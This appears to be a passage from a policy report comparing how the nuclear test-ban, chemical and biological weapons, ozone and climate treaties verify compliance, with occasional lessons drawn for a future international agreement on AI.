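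Opponents of the treaty have argued since the 1990s that a ban on all explosions is unwise if nobody can detect the smallest ones. Supporters reply that such small tests are of limited use for developing new weapons. Floyd goes further, saying that any country developing a nuclear weapon would have to test it and that everyone would know. But South Africa built its six bombs without any confirmed test. The network is better suited to catching a country that tests a powerful new design, as North Korea did.

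On 30 September 2026 the United States set off underground chemical explosives to improve its own detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). As of July 2026, the CTBTO counted North Korea as the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. Countries have tested on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The treaty accounts for only part of the decline, because all five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed it and the United States now relies on computer simulations to check its warheads. Russia says it will resume testing only if the United States does so first.

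## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, and governments later banned the weapons themselves in two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 members, with only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside it. The CWC has about 100 inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the BWC has a support office of four people in Geneva.

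### What chemical plants must declare

A country that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it owns and any plant that has produced them since 1946. It must then destroy its weapons while inspectors watch. Civilian industry was a harder problem for the treaty's drafters, because ordinary factories handle many chemicals that are poisonous or can be turned into poisons in a few steps.

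To deal with this, the drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone means to harm people with it. In March 2026, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director general, applied this definition to epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments say killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The drafters also sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, for routine inspections, and added a category for other large plants. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) is the source for the inspection figures.

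| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and ingredients with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 10 |
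| Other chemical production facilities | Large plants making unlisted organic chemicals | Many makers of solvents and pesticides | 130 |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against attack. For the other categories, companies tell a national authority what they make, and the authority passes the figures to The Hague. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours before visiting a Schedule 3 or unlisted one. They check the declaration against the company's records and the equipment on site, and may take samples.

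About 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, so 200 visits a year cover about 4 per cent of them. That may deter a company from cheating, but it is far from a full audit. Arias warned that insecurity and rising travel costs could prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 industry inspections it had planned for 2026. Late payments had already forced it to take €3 million from its reserve in 2025.

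Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because the treaty protects their trade secrets through managed access, a set of rules on what a host may hide. Staff may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the rest of the recipe stays secret. The host may also limit how many rooms inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. If the host refuses to show something, it must try to satisfy them another way. Some proposals for inspecting AI data centres borrow from managed access.

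### Destroying 72,000 tonnes

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, including some 40,000 tonnes in Russia and about 28,000 in the United States. The treaty required them to destroy these weapons by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Members expected the delays and decided in 2011 to let the work continue under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against. This was sensible because both countries were destroying their weapons and a penalty would not have sped them up.

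The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a country that owns chemical weapons to pay for destroying them, so the OPCW did not have to cover what was by far the largest expense. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to finish destroying its stockpile in 1994 at a cost of about $2 billion. The work eventually cost around $40 billion, partly because people living near the depots objected to incinerators and the army had to develop other methods. Foreign donors helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. The OPCW's whole budget is around €80 million a year.

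Japan has not finished destroying the chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared munitions and other items. The 72,300 tonnes also include only what governments chose to declare. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

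### Syria's incomplete declaration

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's government, and Syria joined the CWC to avoid them (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried away the last of these in June 2014, and an American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The removal of Syria's declared arsenal took about nine months, during a civil war, and is probably the OPCW's greatest achievement.

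But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors took samples at Syrian sites and found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not mentioned. Syrian officials repeatedly revised their account without clearing up the contradictions. The OPCW listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of weapons, and by March 2026 it had settled only seven.

Attacks also continued. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no authority to identify the attacker. A joint team with the UN had that authority from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to create their own Investigation and Identification Team. Russia voted against it but could not block it, because the OPCW's annual conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. An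 AI agency would benefit from a similar rule.

In April 2020 the team blamed Syria's air force for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more. OPCW members gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, disclose its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, Assad's government did none of these.

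In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation, a penalty they had never imposed before. The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, when Assad had almost won the war. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic".

### What inspectors found after Assad

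Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back within weeks. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, after what the OPCW called "11 years of obstruction" (Global Issues' *Syria* (2025)). Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now suspected more than 100 others. Over the following year, its teams visited 20 places, interviewed weapons scientists and collected thousands of documents.

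Even with a willing government, inspectors lost evidence. In August 2025, experts from Assad's programme told them about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria to leave the cylinders in place until the area was safe to visit. When its team arrived on 27 January 2026, they were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The team found parts there that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria promised to investigate.

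In May 2026, Syria reported finding 54 aerial bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah, 25 munitions resembling the rockets fired at Ghouta, and ingredients for sarin (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). Syrian authorities also detained 18 people whom they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of what had been found (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every demanded measure first, but the Council acted while the search continued, citing a "significant change in circumstances". This seems reasonable, because the people responsible for the violations had lost power and the OPCW needed their successors' help.

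Syria destroyed 42 bombs in August, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, reported that in early November inspectors identified equipment that had probably been used to produce or deploy chemical weapons. Unexploded bombs still make some storage sites dangerous to enter.

The inspectors had therefore been right for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the weapons until the government that had hidden them fell.

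### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the CWC, any member can demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any place in another member's territory. The accused government learns of the inspection as little as 12 hours before the team reaches its border, and it has no right to refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection cannot start without a vote in favour.

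No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, though the OPCW still has to keep a team ready for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", and Arias's detailed account of the OPCW's inspections in March 2026 mentioned no challenge inspections.

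Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to politics, saying that governments do not invoke the procedure when the violator has a powerful protector. That can be only part of the explanation, because Russia could not have found the 30 other votes it needed to block an inspection of Syria. But a protector can still retaliate against the accuser and later veto any penalty in the Security Council.

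Accusers also have practical reasons to hesitate. They must name a place, which may reveal how they learned about it. The accused government can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but four and a half days is plenty of time to clean a laboratory, and an inspection that then found nothing would make a guilty government look innocent.

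Governments usually have an easier option than a formal challenge. In Syria, a 2013 decision had already given the OPCW special inspection rights, so a challenge would have added little. Britain invited OPCW experts to test samples from Salisbury. Ukraine has done the same on its battlefields, where three OPCW visits confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas that the treaty prohibits as a method of warfare. Such invitations work when the victim controls the evidence, but not when a government may have attacked its own people, as some accuse Sudan's army of doing. Arias told members in March that he had no authority to act there on his own initiative.

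### A biological ban based on trust

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons first, since a chemical ban would need elaborate verification. The United States renounced its own biological weapons the following year, after deciding they had little military value. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections. The resulting treaty bans biological agents in types and quantities with no peaceful justification, but created no inspectorate.

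A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the only complaint to the Council in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry. In April 2026 the Russian politician Dmitri Medvedev accused the United States and its allies of running more than 300 suspicious laboratories worldwide. He offered no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). However, no treaty body could visit the laboratories and settle the matter.

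The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, broke it from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

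Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research and left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts denied it. Further visits under a 1992 agreement with Russia stopped within a few years, and the visitors never entered the main military laboratories.

In 1995 BWC members started negotiating a protocol to add verification. The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, allowed inspectors to make random visits and let members request investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Some other countries also had doubts, but the American decision ended the talks.

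Managed access had helped persuade the chemical industry to accept inspections, but it is harder to apply to biotechnology. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. The objection to inspections therefore had some merit, although the United States was also protecting its own military research.

Only transparency reporting remains. Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. In recent years, only a little over half of the members (more than 100) have filed one. Some let only other governments read their reports, and nobody checks whether the reports are true. The support office collects the reports and helps run meetings. It started with three staff in 2006, and members added a fourth post in 2022.

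That year they also set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. By the end of August 2026, governments had formally or provisionally agreed to 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But a deal is further off than this figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and governments can abandon the parts they have agreed to if they can't settle the rest. Iran and Russia have raised objections, and in August the United States questioned any reference to "legally-binding" verification. Less than a year earlier, President Trump had promised the UN that his government would develop an AI system for verifying the treaty.

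The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not produce inspectors, because the draft would hand verification to another working group, which would still have to decide what to check and whether the rules should be binding.

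### Did the inspectors make the difference?

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compare the treaties and conclude that inspection has been vital to the OPCW and that its absence has undermined the BWC. But a simple count of attacks suggests the opposite. Since 1997 Syria has repeatedly used chemical weapons, and Western governments accuse Russia of doing so, while there is little sign that any government has waged biological war since 1975. The count doesn't show that inspectors make things worse, because biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and a small biological attack could pass for a natural outbreak.

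The destruction of 72,300 tonnes is also weaker evidence that inspection works than it seems. Gas had lost much of its military value by the 1990s, because modern armies have protective suits and masks, and nuclear and precise conventional weapons do more damage. Many of the old shells were leaking, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985, twelve years before the CWC took effect. Russia and the United States would probably have destroyed much of their arsenals anyway, and inspectors mainly allowed each to see that the other was doing so.

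Biological weapons are harder to inspect, too. A military chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes and needs large plants and stores, whereas a biological programme can keep a few frozen vials and grow more when needed, in fermenters that also make vaccines. Steam and bleach destroy most of the evidence. Governments may therefore have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons because those weapons were easier to inspect. If so, the inspectorate exists partly because of differences between the two cases that people attribute to it.

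Iraq offers a better test, because the same inspectors looked for both kinds of weapon there after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the UN's inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Confronted with the figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted putting them in bombs and missiles only after the head of its weapons programmes defected that August.

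Inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme, at least a large one that has to buy supplies abroad. In Iraq it took them four years, even though the country had been defeated and the Security Council had ordered it to let them inspect any site. Neither the BWC nor the protocol that failed in 2001 would have given them that much access.

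## The ozone treaty: a funded phase-out checked by measuring the atmosphere

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out almost all the chemicals it originally covered, even though the treaty has no inspectors. It protects the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift up to this layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

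### From a framework to dated cuts

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed its members to cooperate on research and left any limits on ozone-depleting chemicals to later agreements. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998.

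The treaty defines consumption in a way that governments can calculate from factory and customs records:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty also weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, while a tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten. A country can choose which chemicals within a group to cut first, as long as the weighted total stays within its limit.

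The treaty needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. It met this condition in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. The rule ensured that most of the big users were bound, without giving each of dozens of named states a veto, as the nuclear test ban does. An AI treaty could count shares of the world's compute in the same way, although the United States probably has enough to block the treaty alone.

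Halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but the negotiators had included a way to tighten the limits. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members can adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, which must now include majorities of both richer and developing countries. The adjustment needs no ratification by national parliaments and binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends formal notice. *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995) records one set that members agreed in December 1995 and that took effect the following August. Earlier adjustments had turned the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the deadline forward to 1996.

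Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries are to cut their use by 80 per cent or more by 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The protocol's adjustment procedure would suit an AI treaty with a compute threshold, because members could change an outdated number without a new round of ratification.

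### Trade bans and a longer timetable

Countries that stayed out of the treaty risked losing their trade in CFCs. Article 4 required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. From 1993 a further ban covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992. The threat grew with each new member, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. A non-member could avoid the ban if it supplied data showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. A similar ban on trade in HFCs, under the Kigali Amendment, does not start until 2033.

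Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. Under the adjusted timetable, they had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, fourteen years later than richer countries. China and India joined only after richer governments had also agreed, in 1990, to pay for the phase-out.

### The Multilateral Fund

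Richer countries pay into the Multilateral Fund in shares based on the UN's scale of assessments. The fund has provided $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It covers the extra cost of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory that switches to another gas, but not the factory's ordinary expenses. Its task is therefore much narrower than that of climate finance in general.

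An executive committee of seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones approves each project, so neither side can spend the money alone. The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of the work. For larger programmes, a country signs an agreement that sets yearly limits on its consumption and divides the grant into instalments. An independent check usually has to confirm that the country stayed within its limits before it receives the next instalment. If it did not, the committee can reduce the grant. These checks are the treaty's closest equivalent to inspections, and governments accept them as a condition of funding.

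Members renew the fund every three years. From 1994 to 2023, each budget was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The budget then rose to $965 million for 2024–2026, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that much of this was money left over from the previous period. The table compares the 2024–2026 budget with the one members agreed in Kigali in November 2026.

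| Source of money, $ million | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
| Money carried over | 428.7 | 335 |
| Interest | 10.7 | Not listed separately |
| Total | 965 | 695 |

New contributions will therefore fall by almost a third. The treaty's technology and economics panel had estimated that developing countries needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported, so the new budget covers at most 57 per cent of that. The shortage may be less severe than it looks, because the fund has been slow to use its money. The Multilateral Fund reported approving $138.2 million of projects in 2025, while its three-year budget averaged $322 million a year.

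### Help before penalties

Each government reports its production and trade to the treaty's secretariat every year. If the figures show a breach, a committee of ten members asks for an explanation and helps the government draw up a plan to comply. Other members can also raise concerns about a country, and a country can report itself. The annual meeting of all members makes the final decision and can offer aid, issue a caution or suspend treaty rights, including the right to trade in the chemicals with other members.

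Russia used the procedure in 1995, when it admitted it could not stop making CFCs by the January 1996 deadline. Its economy had shrunk sharply since the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Members supported international aid for the phase-out but restricted where Russia could export its CFCs and demanded regular progress reports. Russia objected to the export limits. Ten donor governments and the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, then helped pay to close the factories. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late. Harsher penalties might have driven Russia out of the treaty with its factories still running.

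The procedure is still in regular use. In November 2025 members adopted all nine non-compliance decisions that the committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The committee will have more work because of HFCs. A briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that 14 of 122 countries had reported using more HFCs than their baseline (EIA, 2025). Some of the figures were for 2023, before the first limits on developing countries took effect, so not all 14 were breaking the rules. Saint Lucia, one of the 14, has a deferral until its 2026 figures are available. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption fell in 2024.

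### What has happened to the ozone

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That figure covers only the uses the treaty restricts, and factories may still use the same chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients for other products. The treaty's drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstocks would escape, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Members discussed feedstocks in 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

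The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. In late 2026, researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full 2026 assessment was due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

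The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show much about the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to unusually strong cold winds around Antarctica. An American team estimated that the hole would have been about 2.6 million to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

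### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, became the treaty's hardest verification test. By 2010 the phase-out applied to every member, and governments were reporting almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but the leaks should have declined gradually.

Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas without knowing who released it. CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. The air held about 5.4 million tonnes of it in 2012, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down that year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes that year, new emissions of about 54,000 tonnes must have made up the difference. The estimate is uncertain because scientists know the gas's lifetime and how air circulates only approximately.

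In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that average emissions were 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, plus or minus 5,000 tonnes, a rise of about a quarter. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. A widening gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres suggested that the source was in the north.

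In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located part of the source. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 levels rose when the wind came from polluted areas. They then used weather models to trace the gas to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Too few stations were close enough to tell whether the rest came from elsewhere in China or from another country.

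Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. In the meantime, campaigners and journalists had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, and China had stepped up inspections, though these uncovered far too little illegal production to explain the emissions. The treaty's members never formally found China in breach, so publicity and Chinese enforcement probably did more to end the production than the non-compliance procedure did.

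The atmospheric stations exposed a breach that national reports did not show, but only after more than five years. They could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. They also measured only the CFC-11 that escaped into the air, which can be much less than the amount factories made. Montzka and colleagues estimated that foam and other products held between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 by the start of 2020, much of which will leak out over the coming decades.

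Governments are now arguing about a similar gap for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Reported emissions do not match atmospheric estimates, according to KT Press. An estimate in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) attributes about 15 per cent of the warming effect of all HFCs in 2019 to this gas. Members agreed in 2025 to improve regional monitoring of controlled gases. But WMO warned the following September that the network tracking ozone itself was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

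### Why the treaty worked

The CFC industry had few enough major producers for governments to negotiate with them. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. This concentration helps explain why countries reached an early agreement, but it explains less about later compliance, because by the 2010s hidden workshops could make CFC-11. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but cheaper computing could make it easier for others to catch up.

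Substitutes mattered too, though many were not ready in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and no one had to buy them. The treaty created a market for them. Electronics companies, which had thought they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, found they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning. For AI, a safer way to build a model might be a substitute, but a company asked to give up a more capable model has no obvious replacement to sell.

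American industry came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected domestic rules that would put it at a disadvantage abroad. The treaty was also an unusually good bargain for the United States, its most powerful member. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official estimate that it would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

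The Montreal Protocol's rules still worked when industry resisted, but far more slowly. The treaty restricts methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, with the same kinds of trade bans, reports and non-compliance procedure as CFCs, so comparing the two helps separate industry's influence from that of the rules. American strawberry growers and other users of methyl bromide argued that they had no adequate replacement. In 2005, when richer countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Most of the remaining farm uses took another decade or so to phase out.

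## The climate treaties: national pledges, review and finance

Governments have been negotiating over the climate for more than thirty years, and greenhouse gases are still building up in the atmosphere. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they adopted in May 1992, aims to stabilise these gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify that level. Richer countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. As a group they met it, mainly because industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed.

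World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the annual "emissions gap" report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). This total includes methane and other gases, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year after that, which puts them more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 356 parts per million in 1992 to about 425.

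### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. A country that exceeded its limit could buy spare allowances from another or pay for cuts in a developing country. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and it entered into force only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

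Kyoto had the strongest enforcement rules of any climate treaty. The ten-member enforcement branch of its compliance committee could declare a country in breach. A country that exceeded its emissions limit would have to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period and would lose the right to sell allowances. The branch suspended several countries, including Greece in 2008 and Ukraine in 2011, from carbon trading because of faulty emissions accounts.

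Canada withdrew before it could be penalised for missing its target. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal and said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the end of the period, so the enforcement branch never ruled on Canada's emissions. The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed, because it would have reduced their allowances for the next period, and they could decline to take a target for that period, as Japan and Russia did.

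All 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, nine of them by buying allowances or credits, but the largest cuts came from the Soviet collapse, before the protocol existed. The second round, for 2013–2020, covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions. Its legal text entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

### Pledges that each country chooses

After failing to agree on a full successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in 2009, governments adopted a different design in Paris in December 2015. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Every member, rich or poor, decides for itself what to contribute. It must submit a pledge, officially called a nationally determined contribution, every five years and take domestic measures aimed at meeting it, but it has no clear legal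 duty to meet the pledge.

The word "shall" nearly stopped the Paris Agreement on the last afternoon of negotiations. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets, and American officials feared that a binding target would need approval from the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against a treaty like Kyoto. The secretariat called the word a typing error, and the adopted text uses "should" instead.

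The agreement's compliance committee has 12 members and must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative if a government fails to submit a pledge or a compulsory report, but not if a government misses the target it pledged. It can then offer advice, recommend a plan or publish findings of fact. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice took a stricter view of members' duties, advising that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges and that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe reparations. The opinion is not binding, though national courts can draw on it.

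Every five years a global stocktake compares the members' combined progress with the temperature goal. The first, in Dubai in 2023, led to a call for countries to move away from fossil fuels. A stocktake does not assess individual countries, so a government can agree that the world is doing too little without admitting that its own efforts fall short.

### What reviewers may examine

Under rules common to all members, governments report on themselves every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. The main part of a report is an inventory of emissions, which officials mostly calculate by multiplying the amount of an activity by a standard factor. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes. The report also describes progress towards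 the pledge and, for richer countries, the money they have provided to poorer ones.

A team of experts, whom governments nominate and the secretariat selects, then examines the report. They look for missing sources, check whether the calculations follow the rules and question officials, sometimes during a visit to the country. They also examine progress towards the pledge, but they use indicators that the government picked. They may not make political judgements or review whether a pledge, a country's policies or its financial support is adequate. They publish their recommendations, and other governments can question the country in an open session. Kyoto's reviewers had more power because they could replace a doubtful figure with a cautious estimate of their own.

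This verification is limited, because reviewers can catch arithmetic mistakes but have little means of discovering coal that a government left out of its report. In 2021 the Washington Post compared national reports with independent estimates and found that countries were underreporting their emissions by 8.5 billion to 13.3 billion tonnes a year. Much of the gap came from how governments count the carbon that forests absorb, which may be misleading even when it follows the rules. The atmospheric method that exposed secret CFC-11 production is harder to use for carbon dioxide, because land and oceans exchange about twenty times as much of it with the air as people emit.

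Many governments miss even their reporting deadlines. The first reports under the Paris rules were due by the end of 2024. Fewer than half of the members met the deadline, and just over half had filed by late 2025. The second reports are due at the end of 2026.

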